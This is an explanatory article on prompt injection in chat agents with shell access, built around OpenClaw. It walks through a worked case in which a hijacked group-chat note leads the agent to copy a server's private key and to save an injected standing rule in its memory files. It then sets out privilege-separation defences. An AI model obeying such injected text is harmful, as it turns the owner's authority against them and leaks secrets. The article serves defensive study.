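# Prompt injection in chat agents with shell access, and the case for separating message reading from command execution

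## Background on chat agents, shell tools and privileges

Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model receives text from an outsider and follows the instructions in it. The harm depends on what the software containing the model can do. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with the program carrying out the actions the model specifies. Some agents read chat messages, emails and web pages and also have a tool that runs commands on their host machine. A sentence in an email can cause such an agent to run a command with access to everything the agent can reach.

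Security engineers have long protected programs in this position with privilege separation, which means dividing a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the privileges an attacker wants. For a chat agent, this input is untrusted text, meaning any text that someone other than the agent's owner could have written or altered. A privilege is something a process or agent is technically able to do, regardless of its instructions.

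### OpenClaw

Most of the evidence on chat agents with shell access comes from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers or servers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) gives its name at release as Clawdbot, though the first code was called Warelay. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw at the end of that month.

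OpenClaw connects to chat services including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Google Chat, Signal and iMessage. It sends text to a language model and acts on the answer. The model is usually a commercial one hosted elsewhere, such as Claude or GPT, but the owner can also run one locally. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw can then work with local files, shell commands, email, calendars, web services and the user's other accounts. For that it needs the passwords to those accounts, as well as API keys, the secret strings that online services use to identify customers. Owners can also add skills, which are written instructions for particular jobs, sometimes with programs attached. Most skills come from strangers, through marketplaces that together offered more than a million by spring 2026.

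Nobody has a good count of OpenClaw's users. According to *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), published by GitHub, which hosts the project's code, OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies made by other developers) by 26 August 2026. The star count had roughly doubled from the 196,000 that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in mid-February. But people star a project to bookmark it or show appreciation (Lutkevich, *What repos are trending on GitHub?*), and many of them may never install it. *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (China Innovation Watch, 2026) gives a firmer but partial count of more than 100,000 OpenClaw users by March on one server product from the Chinese provider Tencent Cloud.

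### The agent loop

The runtime is the ordinary program around the model. It assembles the model's input, parses the output and executes the actions. Pirch and colleagues surveyed agents of the OpenClaw type and reduced their common behaviour to a short algorithm. They illustrate it with a user's harmless request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

The loop begins when an event arrives. The event is usually a chat message, but it can also be a timer going off or a webhook (an automatic call from another web service). A component called the gateway checks who is allowed to talk to the agent, for instance against a list of approved accounts.

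Next the runtime builds the context, which is all the text the model gets at one step. In the notation of Pirch and colleagues, the first part is a system prompt, p_s = f(I, M_e, T, S, C_e), where I is the files that describe the agent's identity, M_e the relevant long-term memories, T the available tools, S the installed skills and C_e the conversation so far. The second part is the user prompt, which the algorithm sets to p_u = e, so the text of the event becomes the request. For the weather task, the context contains descriptions of a weather service and a spreadsheet tool, and the user's location from memory.

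The runtime sends this list, [p_s, p_u], to the model. The model then either returns a text reply or requests a tool call, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains. A tool call is structured output that names an action and its arguments. In this example, it might request a forecast for a place and a range of dates. The runtime executes the call, appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model, which may now request a call to write the file. These steps repeat until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit. The runtime then sends the reply back through the gateway to the chat.

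OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the same order, with a final stage where the runtime saves the session. Earlier conversation goes back into the context on later turns, so text can influence the agent well after the message that contained it.

Two details of the loop matter for security. First, the model executes nothing itself, and every effect on the machine passes through the runtime, where ordinary code could refuse an action. Second, tool results go into the same list as the owner's request, so if the agent fetches a web page, the page's text appears in the context beside the owner's words. The identity files usually contain warnings against hostile instructions, but these warnings are also text in the list. Pirch and colleagues class them as suggestions to the model, which later context can override, and contrast them with enforcement.

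### Shells and inherited privileges

A shell is a program that reads a line of text as a command and starts the programs it names. Common shells are bash and zsh on Linux and macOS, and PowerShell on Windows. One line can start several programs, pass the output of one to the next and write the result to a file. Someone who can supply arbitrary shell commands can therefore do nearly everything the account's owner could do from the keyboard.

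A running program is a process, and the operating system decides what a process may do largely by the user account it belongs to. When one process starts another, the new process normally inherits that account, along with the environment variables, which are named text values where programs often keep API keys. When the new process opens a file, the system checks the file's permissions against the account, regardless of who thought of the command that started the process or why. The new process can normally reach the same network addresses as its parent, including other machines in the house or office. It can also read login keys and session files in the home directory, because the owner's own programs need the account to have access to them.

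By default, a command inherits its parent process's privileges and environment variables, but a programmer can change this. The parent can switch to a less privileged account before starting the command, clear the environment variables, or run the command in a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and system functions a process can reach. Someone has to set up these restrictions, which also block a good deal of useful work.

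OpenClaw's *Exec tool* describes a shell tool that follows this pattern. Its only required argument is the command, given as a string. The model can also set environment variables, which are added to the inherited environment. The command can create, edit or delete files wherever the host's file system permits, even if the separate tools for writing files are switched off. OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default, and without a sandbox the command runs on the machine that hosts the gateway. Suwansathit and colleagues describe such commands as having full access to the file system and to other processes, though in practice the account's permissions limit that access.

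The runtime handles credentials somewhat more carefully. Before running a command on Linux or macOS, it reads the owner's shell start-up files and leaves out variables that look like secrets. A proxy, off by default, can give the command a stand-in for a stored secret and insert the real value only when a web request goes out. However, values the owner stores as ordinary environment entries are passed in plain text to commands on the host, but not to sandboxed commands.

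*OpenClaw*, a newsletter article on the project, gives a second-hand account of an incident with Steinberger's early prototype that shows what inheritance means for an agent. Steinberger accidentally sent the bot a voice message, though he had not built support for audio. The bot identified the file format, converted the file, found an OpenAI API key among the environment variables, and used it to have OpenAI's service transcribe the recording. No attacker was involved, and Steinberger was delighted, but he had never told the bot to use that key for audio. The bot could use it simply because the process could read it.

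### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command. The early examples were direct. The attacker typed instructions to a chatbot, and they overrode the developer's instructions. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document that the model later processes for someone else.

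A chat agent is vulnerable to both direct and indirect prompt injection. If a stranger in a group chat writes to the agent and it obeys, the injection is direct. If the owner asks for a summary of the inbox and the model follows instructions in one of the emails, the injection is indirect. The gateway's list of approved senders can block the stranger but not the email, because the owner's request started the loop.

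Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never parses the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. They receive everything in the context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Special markers show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are part of the same input, and models have only learned a tendency to respect them, which holds for most inputs but is not guaranteed for any.

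Better markers would not remove every difficulty, because an agent often ought to take guidance from text its owner did not write. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent reads on the page that the issue depends on another one, and it decides to summarise both. The outside text has changed the task in a way that helps the user. Similarly, an agent has to follow a tool's documentation in order to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that a helpful adjustment differs from an injection in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. A web browser records the address from which it loaded a script and can limit the script's rights accordingly, but they argue that an agent has no comparable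 record of where an instruction originated.

Models do not fall for every attempt. But Christodorescu and colleagues object that a guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still leaves the remaining 1% to the attacker. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A 99% refusal rate might be good enough for a spam filter, but it is a poor basis for granting shell access, especially as an attacker can reword the text between attempts.

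The runtime also cannot easily catch what the model has missed. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that the model's output is a control signal, and that a tool call induced by an attacker has the same form as one that serves the owner.

### The threat model

The attacker considered here can send messages to the agent or leave text where the agent will read it. The attacker also knows the agent's source code, which anyone can download if the project is open source, and can therefore practice on a private copy. The attacker has no login on the host, no password for the gateway and no way to edit the configuration, so any attack has to begin with text that the agent reads. Such text includes the written instructions in a stranger's skill. A malicious program that comes with the skill is a separate problem, since it can do damage without deceiving any model.

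In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the maintainers support one operator, or a team whose members trust each other, for each gateway. They warn that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. Commands on the host run without approval prompts by default, which the maintainers say is intentional. They also close reports of prompt injection as needing no action unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login check or a sandbox. Convenience is part of the reason for these choices. Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to find defaults that are both convenient and safe enough, and users complained about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace.

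The position is coherent as long as all the text comes from trusted people, but an agent that reads email and browses the web also takes in text from people who aren't trusted. The maintainers seem aware of this, since their advice is to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and then to "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the damage.

Privilege separation is one way to limit prompt injection. It follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the rights its work requires. The reader processes untrusted text and holds no dangerous tools. The broker, a privileged component made of ordinary code, checks each request against a policy before executing it. Some designs add an actor, a second model that holds the dangerous tools but does not see the raw untrusted text. Requests to the broker are typed, meaning that each has a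 fixed operation name and arguments of restricted form. In the weather example, the reader could request a table of temperatures under a given file name but could not request a shell command.

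## How a chat message becomes a shell command

In this example, a volunteer group has a website, and one member owns an OpenClaw agent that runs on the same server as the site and reads the group's WhatsApp chat. Over two days the members post about forty messages. One, sent from a member's hijacked account, looks like a maintenance note. It asks whoever looks after the server to copy its private key, a secret file that lets its holder log in to the server, to an outside address. The owner, who has not noticed the note, mentions the agent in the group and asks it to summarise the chat and restart the web service. OpenClaw has its default settings, except that the owner has approved this group and their own number.

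### From the chat service to the queue

The note enters OpenClaw through a channel adapter, a module that connects to one chat service. The adapter converts each message into a standard object with a sender, a body, attachments and details of the channel, as freeCodeCamp explains. If the service delivers messages by webhook, the adapter also verifies a signature, which shows that the message came from that service. The adapter cannot detect that someone has hijacked the member's account, because it takes the sender's identity from the chat service.

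OpenClaw then checks the sender. Someone who messages the agent privately for the first time gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores them until the owner approves the code, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*. OpenClaw's *Groups* describes the fixed order in which the runtime checks group messages: the general group policy, then the lists of approved groups and senders, and finally whether the message mentions the agent.

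The owner's message passes all of these checks and starts a run. The note cannot start one because it does not mention the agent, but OpenClaw stores it as context for the next run. By default, this includes text from group members whom the owner has not approved as senders, because the allowlists only control who can trigger the agent. A separate setting, `contextVisibility`, controls what the model can read, and it defaults to "all".

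Next, OpenClaw computes a session key from the agent, the channel and the group, in the form `agent:main:whatsapp:group:<id>`. The key routes the message to its conversation but, according to OpenClaw, is not an authorisation token. By default, private messages from everyone the owner has approved share one main session. Even when sessions have separate keys, an agent with session tools and no sandbox can read, search and message every other session on the gateway.

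The last step before the model is the gateway's queue. It drops duplicates and runs one job at a time in each session so that two runs do not write to the same transcript at once, but it does not check the content of messages. According to OpenClaw's *Messages*, a message that arrives during a run is inserted into that run by default. In a group where several people can trigger the agent, one of them could therefore add instructions to a job that the owner started.

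### What the model receives

The runtime now assembles the context. In the example, it looks roughly like this.

| Part of the context | Who wrote it | How the runtime presents it |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, tools and skills | OpenClaw's developers and the authors of skills | System prompt |
| Workspace and memory files | The owner, and the agent in earlier sessions | Mostly system prompt |
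| About forty chat messages, including the note about the private key | Group members and the hijacked account | "Chat messages since your last reply - for context", with sender names |
| The request for a summary and a restart | The owner | "Current message - respond to this" |

The owner can limit how many stored messages go into the context. A sample OpenClaw configuration sets the limit to 50. Setting it to 0 turns the history off, but then the agent would have nothing to summarise.

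OpenClaw labels chat history, quoted replies and forwarded text as untrusted context. It puts markers that are hard to forge around web pages and emails, usually with a security notice. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, it also removes strings that some self-hosted models would interpret as the start of a new speaker's turn. These measures make it harder to pass off an outsider's text as the owner's. But a model can still act on the note in the example, an ordinary message from a group member that is correctly labeled and isn't disguised as the owner's.

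OpenClaw's draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates the remaining risk from indirect injection as high, because the model may ignore the labels. It rates the risk from direct injection as critical, because the existing measures detect suspicious text without blocking it. These ratings are the maintainers' judgement and are not based on measurements.

The model has to read the note to summarise the chat. A careful model would report that someone has asked for the server's private key, and perhaps warn the owner. But because the note and half of the owner's request both concern the server, a model could also take the note as guidance on how to do the restart. The runtime receives only the model's output, and no ordinary code checks which way the model interpreted the note.

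### The tool calls

Suppose that the model follows the note. It requests two tool calls, shown here with descriptions in place of the actual shell commands.

```
tool:     exec
command:  <restart the web service>
host:     auto

tool:     exec
command:  <read the private key and send it to an outside address>
host:     auto
```

Before running the two calls, the runtime checks whether this agent may use the `exec` tool in this group. It also checks the arguments and, according to OpenClaw, rejects attempts to change certain environment variables that would make the system load a different program from the one named. Both calls pass these checks.

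Neither call has a field for where the request came from. OpenClaw passes identifiers for the sender and the chat to the command's environment, but the owner's message triggered the run, so both commands would presumably carry the owner's identifier. OpenClaw also lets an owner deny `exec` to a group and restore it for one sender, but this restriction has the same problem. If the owner had made their own number the exception, the tool would still be available in the example, because the owner sent the request.

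### The execution policy

The execution policy is the last check before the shell. OpenClaw has five modes, and the example comes out differently in each.

| Mode | Rule | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | No shell commands run | The restart fails along with the copying of the key |
| `allowlist` | Only approved programs run | The restart works if the owner has approved it, and the copying fails unless approved programs can do it |
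| `ask` | Approved programs run, and a person decides on the rest | The owner gets a prompt about the copying |
| `auto` | Approved programs run, and a second model reviews most of the rest | The reviewer allows the copying, denies it or refers it to a person |
| `full` (default) | Commands run without ordinary approval prompts | Both commands run |

The `auto` mode comes closest to the right check, because a reviewing model judges whether the command serves the user's request. The model receives an excerpt of the conversation, with each part labelled by origin. It can approve a low- or medium-risk command once, and if the review fails or takes too long, a person decides. This would probably catch a crude attempt to copy a private key. However, the reviewer is still a language model reading text that an attacker may have influenced, and the owner has to turn the mode on.

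Under the default setting, very little remains to stop the command. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* calls this setting "YOLO mode" and explains that it adds no separate check for disguised commands. The model can request human approval through an argument to the `exec` tool, but when approvals are off, the runtime ignores that argument for calls from a chat channel. Any warning about the note would have to go in the model's reply. The owner can require approval for one run by adding `/exec ask=always` to the message, but this mainly helps an owner who already suspects something.

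### The privileges of the command

Since sandboxing is off, `auto` sends both commands to a shell on the gateway's machine, where they run under the gateway's account. Copying the key works because that account can read the file. The command could also read OpenClaw's records, which include login data for the chat services, keys for the model provider and transcripts of earlier conversations. According to the draft threat model, these tokens are stored on disk in plain text, protected only by file permissions.

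Restarting the web service, the harmless half of the request, often requires administrator rights. If the owner gave the account general administrator rights to allow restarts, the command that copies the key also runs with those rights. A rule that lets the account use administrator rights only to restart that service would prevent this, but it takes more effort to set up.

The key could leak even if the shell's outbound network connections were blocked. The `exec` tool returns a command's output to the model, and OpenClaw automatically posts the model's final reply to the group, so an attacker could instead have used the note to request the key in the summary. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, agents with the message tool can also write to other conversations and other chat services by default.

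Every check on this path worked as its designers intended. The group was on the list, the owner was an approved sender, the labels were correct, and the policy permitted shell commands. The attack in the example does not need a software bug, although bugs can make an attack easier and auditors have found many in OpenClaw.

### Shared accounts, shared context and shared authority

Moving the shell into a separate program may help, depending on what the two programs still share. There are three possibilities.

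- **Process and account.** Two components share a process if they run as one program with the same memory. They share an account if the operating system gives them the same permissions, even when they are separate processes.
- **Context.** Two pieces of text share a context if they are both in the input that the model receives at one step, as the note and the owner's request are.
- **Authority.** Two components share authority if one carries out what the other requests without an independent check.

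OpenClaw can already run commands in a separate program. OpenClaw's *Run a node host* describes this program, the node host, which is usually on another machine. The gateway still receives the messages and runs the model. When the model issues a shell command, the gateway forwards it to the node host, which runs it and returns the output.

In the example, the owner might keep the gateway on a computer at home and run a node host on the web server. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the node host as a privileged process that waits for the gateway's requests. Commands now run in a different process, account and machine from the gateway. But the note is still in the same context as the owner's request, so the model still produces the same two calls, and the gateway forwards both. The node host has its own approval settings, which also default to `full` with no prompts, so it runs both commands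 and the key leaves the server.

Moving the shell has changed which files are at risk, because a command on the web server cannot directly read the owner's files at home. But if `host` is set to `auto` and there is no sandbox, the model can send each call to either the gateway or the node.

If the owner gives the node host its own allowlist, the node refuses any program not on the list, whatever the gateway sends, so the two no longer fully share authority. For commands that need approval, OpenClaw stores the command and its working directory before asking, and the node runs that stored version, so nobody can substitute a different command after approval. This safeguard has no effect when the settings don't require approval.

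The next table compares several arrangements that OpenClaw's documentation describes.

| Arrangement | Process and account | Context | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands run on the gateway's machine | Same account | Shared | Shared |
| Node host with default settings | Separate | Shared | Shared |
| Node host with its own allowlist | Separate | Shared | Partly separate |
| Each incoming email gets its own session with the same agent | Same account | Separate from other conversations | Shared, since the agent keeps its tools |
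| An agent without tools summarises outside text for the main agent | Usually same account | The main agent receives only the summary | Shared if the main agent follows instructions in the summary |

A separate context achieves little when the privileges stay the same. OpenClaw, for example, can give each Gmail message its own session, which keeps a hostile email out of the owner's main conversation. The maintainers point out that this does not change the agent's tools or workspace permissions. A hostile email could therefore still cause the agent to run a shell command from its own session.

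OpenClaw's maintainers recommend using a summarising agent for untrusted content, which resembles the reader in a privilege-separated design. The weak point is that the summary is free text and can repeat an instruction from the original. By default, OpenClaw lets any agent message any other, so the maintainers advise owners to restrict which agents the summarising agent can message.

### How injected text persists

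The note can still work after the day it arrives. Later turns include earlier conversation in the context, so the text may still be there when the owner makes another request next week.

Workspace files can preserve the text for longer, and in a more trusted position. OpenClaw inserts certain workspace files into the system prompt, and the agent can write to its workspace. Suppose the note asks the agent to record a standing rule for future restarts, and the model saves the rule in one of these files. A week later, the owner asks for a restart in a private message. The note is not in that conversation, but the rule is in the system prompt, without the label that marked the note as untrusted. The rule carried over from a conversation with outsiders because group chats and private messages to the same agent share one workspace and memory.

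*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) identifies this as a distinct risk, where poisoned history or notes carry unsafe instructions across turns. The paper is a design proposal and does not test how often this happens. The mechanism follows fairly directly from how OpenClaw builds the context, but the attack works only if the model writes the rule and later follows it.

An early 2026 copy of OpenClaw's security policy treats `MEMORY.md` and the other memory files as trusted local state, and OpenClaw excludes reports of attacks that need write access to them. This exclusion makes sense for an attacker who has already broken into the machine. In the example, however, the agent itself has write access, and the outsider only has to get it to change the files.

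Other files pose the same problem. OpenClaw can reload a skill when its instruction file changes, so an edit to that file takes effect on the next turn. The agent can also run on a timer, without anyone sending it a message, and these runs use the main session by default.

The maintainers have closed one route of this kind. Since version 2026.4.23, the agent's configuration tool can change only a short list of settings, according to OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software. The advisory explains that OpenClaw's security model does not treat the language model as a trusted party. But the gateway's configuration is a file in the owner's home directory, and an unsandboxed shell command can edit any file the account can write to. The restriction therefore protects much less when the agent also has an unrestricted shell.

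A sandbox can keep the note's instructions from persisting. OpenClaw has a setting that gives sandboxed group sessions no access to the workspace, which would stop the agent from writing the note's rule there.

### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's rule is one trusted owner or team per gateway, so people who might attack each other need separate gateways with separate passwords and keys, and preferably separate operating-system accounts or machines.

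There are good reasons for this, and for the maintainers' refusal to count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. An outsider who gets a model to follow injected instructions has not broken a login check or escaped from a sandbox, and the maintainers cannot patch the model's tendency to follow them. If they accepted every successful injection as a vulnerability, they would have an endless supply of reports and no way to close them. The advice on hostile users is also sound. If two rivals each have their own gateway on their own machine, neither can use their agent to read the other's files. The default settings also keep strangers from giving the agent orders, so the maintainers' claim, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape", is fair as far as access by strangers is concerned.

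The trust model is based on who sends a message, but an injection can still reach the agent through an approved sender. That sender can forward or quote a message, paste a document or ask about a web page, and the agent then reads text that someone else wrote. In the example, the agent has one owner, and only the owner gave it an order. Separate gateways for hostile users would not have helped, because the person behind the hijacked account never needed to use the gateway.

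*Prompt injection* acknowledges that an attack can succeed "even if only you can message the bot". It describes using a strong model as the first and cheapest layer of defence, and recommends tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxing for anything the owner could not accept losing. The documentation describes the weakness accurately, but the default settings leave the owner to fix it.

It is not always clear whether letting the model see text from unapproved senders counts as a vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026) records that before version 2026.4.2, OpenClaw let messages from unapproved people in a Slack thread into the context when an approved person replied. The entry describes this as a bypass of the sender allowlist and gives it a low severity of 2.3 out of 10. However, OpenClaw's current documentation treats a report as a hardening suggestion if it shows only that the model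 can see quoted or earlier text from unapproved senders, and gives `contextVisibility` as the remedy.

Limiting the context to approved senders does not suit the example, because it would hide the other members' messages, which the agent has to summarise, as well as the note. It also would not help if the owner pasted the note into their own message, since the runtime would record the owner as the sender.

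Sandboxing is a stronger option, but the documentation is inconsistent about whether it is on by default. The draft threat model lists a Docker sandbox as the default, while the pages on the exec tool and on prompt injection say sandboxing is off until the owner enables it. Those pages are probably right, since they are more specific and consistent with each other.

*Groups* describes a configuration that would have protected the key. Group sessions run in a sandbox without shell tools, while the owner's private conversation runs on the host with full tools. The agent could then summarise the chat in the group, and the owner could ask for the restart privately. The owner has to keep the two requests separate, though, because with the default session settings the agent in the private conversation can read the group's transcript. If the owner asks there for "a summary of the group and a restart",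 the agent may bring the note back into a context with full shell access.

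## The theoretical case for separation

The main ideas behind the argument for separating message reading from command execution date from the 1970s, when many people began to share one computer. Engineers later applied these ideas to network programs that strangers could attack.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They started from the fact that security is a negative requirement, meaning an engineer has to show that nobody can do a forbidden thing by any route. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the principles aim to make flaws rarer and less serious.

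Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects the misuse of a privilege. On the volunteer group's server, summarising the chat requires only the right to read it, and restarting the web service requires only the right to restart that service. By default, OpenClaw lets both jobs do anything the gateway's account can do.

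Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An agent's runtime can check every tool call but, as the private-key example showed, it cannot identify whose text prompted the call.

Two more of the principles matter for a broker. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part small, because someone has to read its code line by line to find the forbidden routes that ordinary use never exercises. Fail-safe defaults means listing what the system permits and refusing everything else. A mistake in that list usually blocks something legitimate and a user complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, and perhaps nobody notices.

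Saltzer and Schroeder also listed "separation of privilege", which is a different idea from privilege separation. It means requiring two keys to open a lock, as with a safe-deposit box. An agent whose commands need a person's approval works this way.

They described the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one may still be sound, but its designer should find out whether the violation matters.

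### The confused deputy

Least privilege does not solve everything, because some programs need a powerful privilege to do their job. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how, about eleven years earlier, such a program destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

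Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could have refused to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused to write to its own directory, but some users might have had legitimate access to it. It could have blocked the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

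Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources.

He recommended capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would hold no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

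Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, classed the most dangerous form of prompt injection as a confused deputy attack, since an agent uses its owner's authority to follow instructions in an outsider's text. The agent is in a worse position than Tymshare's compiler, whose user could choose only a file name, because text in an agent's context can influence both the action the model takes and its arguments. The compiler's programmers also knew whose authority they intended to use for each line that wrote a file. A model cannot reliably tell whose wishes a command serves, so ordinary code outside the model has to track whose authority each command uses.

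A broker can also become a confused deputy. In the weather example, the reader sends the broker a table of temperatures and a file name to save it under. If the broker accepts any name and can write anywhere in the home directory, a hijacked reader could send the name of one of the agent's own instruction files, and the broker would overwrite it. The broker should write only to a folder the owner has chosen for this purpose.

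### OpenSSH's monitor and its unprivileged child

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divided OpenSSH, a remote login program that strangers could attack over the internet. Its server needs superuser privileges, meaning control of the whole machine, for as long as a connection lasts. It uses them to sign with the machine's secret key, create terminals and start processes under a user's account.

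Before the change, the process with these privileges also parsed everything that arrived from the network. A single error in the parsing code could let a stranger take control of the machine without a password.

Provos and colleagues split the process in two. A monitor keeps the privileges, and a child process handles the network traffic. Before the user logs in, the child runs under an otherwise unused account and sees an empty directory as its entire file system. It can ask the monitor for privileged operations only in a fixed order:

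1. The child asks for numbers to use in the key exchange, which come from a file it cannot open. It also asks the monitor to sign a hash, a short digest of the values exchanged so far. It may make each request once.
2. After the key exchange, the child may ask only whether a given user is allowed to log in.
3. The child may then submit a password or another proof of identity, which the monitor checks.
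4. If the proof is valid, the first child exits and the monitor starts a new one with the user's own privileges. The new child can request a few further operations, such as creating a terminal.

The monitor has a table of the requests it accepts at each stage, and it shuts down if the child sends any other. The child never receives the secret key, only a signature made with it. When the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens the device and passes the open file to the child. An open file passed this way is the closest thing in ordinary Unix to one of Hardy's capabilities.

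The monitor also decides whether a login succeeds. A hijacked child can report that a password was correct, but the monitor checks the password against its own records. Provos and colleagues point out that a sandbox around the undivided program, by contrast, cannot detect whether anyone has logged in, so it has to permit everything a logged-in user might need.

OpenSSH and the outside libraries it used came to about 26,000 lines of code. After the split, 67.7% of these lines ran without special privileges and the rest ran with them. In OpenSSH's own code, the unprivileged share was about three quarters. The monitor took up only 900 lines. The split required changing about 950 lines of existing code and adding roughly 3,000. Logins and file transfers took almost exactly as long as before.

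Provos and colleagues estimated from these counts that two thirds of future programming errors would not give an attacker extra privileges. The estimate assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly through the code, and it doesn't account for how easily an attacker can reach each line. Their review of five known flaws is better evidence. Each flaw could have given an attacker superuser privileges in the undivided program.

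| Location of the flaw | Did the attacker have to log in first? | Privileges gained with separation |
|---|---|---|
| Function that processes network packets | No | Those of the unprivileged child |
| zlib, an outside compression library | No | Those of the unprivileged child |
| Challenge-response login | No | Those of the unprivileged child |
| Channel code | Yes | Those of the logged-in user |
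| Passing of Kerberos login tickets | Yes | Those of the logged-in user |

These results come from working out which process would run the faulty code. Some of the flaws were unknown when Provos and colleagues built the separation, so they could not have designed it around them. No audit of OpenSSH's own source code could have found the zlib flaw. OpenSSH's developers later made privilege separation mandatory.

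### The bound on damage

In their security analysis, Provos and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the child. The attacker could still open network connections to machines that trust this one's address, collect some information about the system, or use up its memory and processor time. The attacker could also send the monitor malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug, and could presumably submit a hash of their choice for signature, which would get them one signature but not the key.

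The same reasoning gives a bound for any divided program, including an agent. Let R be everything the reader can do with its own privileges, Q the set of requests it can send, and B(q) the effects of request q, which are empty if the broker refuses it. Then a hijacked reader can cause at most

R ∪ ⋃ B(q), taken over all q in Q.

A hijacked reader can do whatever its own privileges allow, plus whatever the broker will do at its request. This bound holds if the broker has no exploitable bug and the operating system keeps the reader and the broker separate. It doesn't depend on how the reader behaves, so the designer can suppose that every message hijacks the reader and still work out the worst outcome.

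Suppose the reader on the volunteer group's server has no tools, and the broker accepts only requests to restart the web service. The note about the private key could then cause an unwanted restart, or many if the broker doesn't limit them. The note could also make the summary false. It could not copy the key, because the reader cannot open the file and the broker has no operation that opens it.

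If the broker accepts any shell command as a string and runs it, Q includes every command, and the union of the B(q) is everything the broker's account can do. If the undivided agent used the same account, the split does not lower the bound, however carefully the designer has isolated the reader's process. OpenClaw's node host with default settings is close to this case.

R needs as much attention as the broker because even a reader without tools produces text that somebody may see. Willison warns that a model that handles both private data and untrusted text can put the private data in the address of a link or image. The data leaves the machine when the owner clicks the link or the chat program loads the image. He would therefore bar such a model from producing outbound links or images.

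### Models with and without the untrusted text

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, apply privilege separation to models with a compact notation. T is the trusted text, such as the system prompt and the owner's task. U is the untrusted text, such as web pages and bug reports. I_t is the history of the agent's reasoning and actions up to step t. An undivided agent chooses its next action A_t from all three:

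A_t = π(T, U, I_t)

Here π stands for how the model turns its input into an action. Since U is part of the input, an attacker who can write some of U can try to change A_t. Training can make this harder but does not remove U from the formula.

In a strictly separated agent, a privileged component chooses the action without the untrusted text:

A_t = π_p(T_p, ∅, I_t,p)

The subscript p marks the privileged component and its own copies of the trusted text and history, and ∅ means the component receives no untrusted text. Nothing an attacker writes in U can directly change the component's choice, even if the model readily follows injected instructions.

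This holds only if T_p and I_t,p are free of the attacker's text. If the history includes the output of a command that printed an outsider's email, the privileged model still receives the email's text. The same problem arises if its input includes a workspace file containing a standing rule that came from an injected note. A designer therefore has to trace where every piece of the privileged model's input came from.

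Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and three similar agents all put trusted and untrusted data in one context, so these agents follow the first formula. The agents also enforced file access limits at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system in which the model is an untrusted user, the tools are system calls and the runtime is the kernel. In this comparison, protecting the files should not depend on the model behaving well.

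### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison's dual-LLM pattern uses two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model, called the actor here, takes the owner's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model, called the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. The controller carries out the actor's actions and passes values between the two models. It is not a full broker in the basic pattern because it does not check actions against a policy.

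Willison's example is a request to summarise the latest email. The actor sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text under the name `$VAR1`. The actor receives only this name. It then sends a command to summarise `$VAR1`, and the controller replaces the name with the real text before passing the request to the reader. The controller stores the reader's summary as `$VAR2` and notifies the actor that the job is done. The actor then sends a command to display `$VAR2`, and the owner sees the summary.

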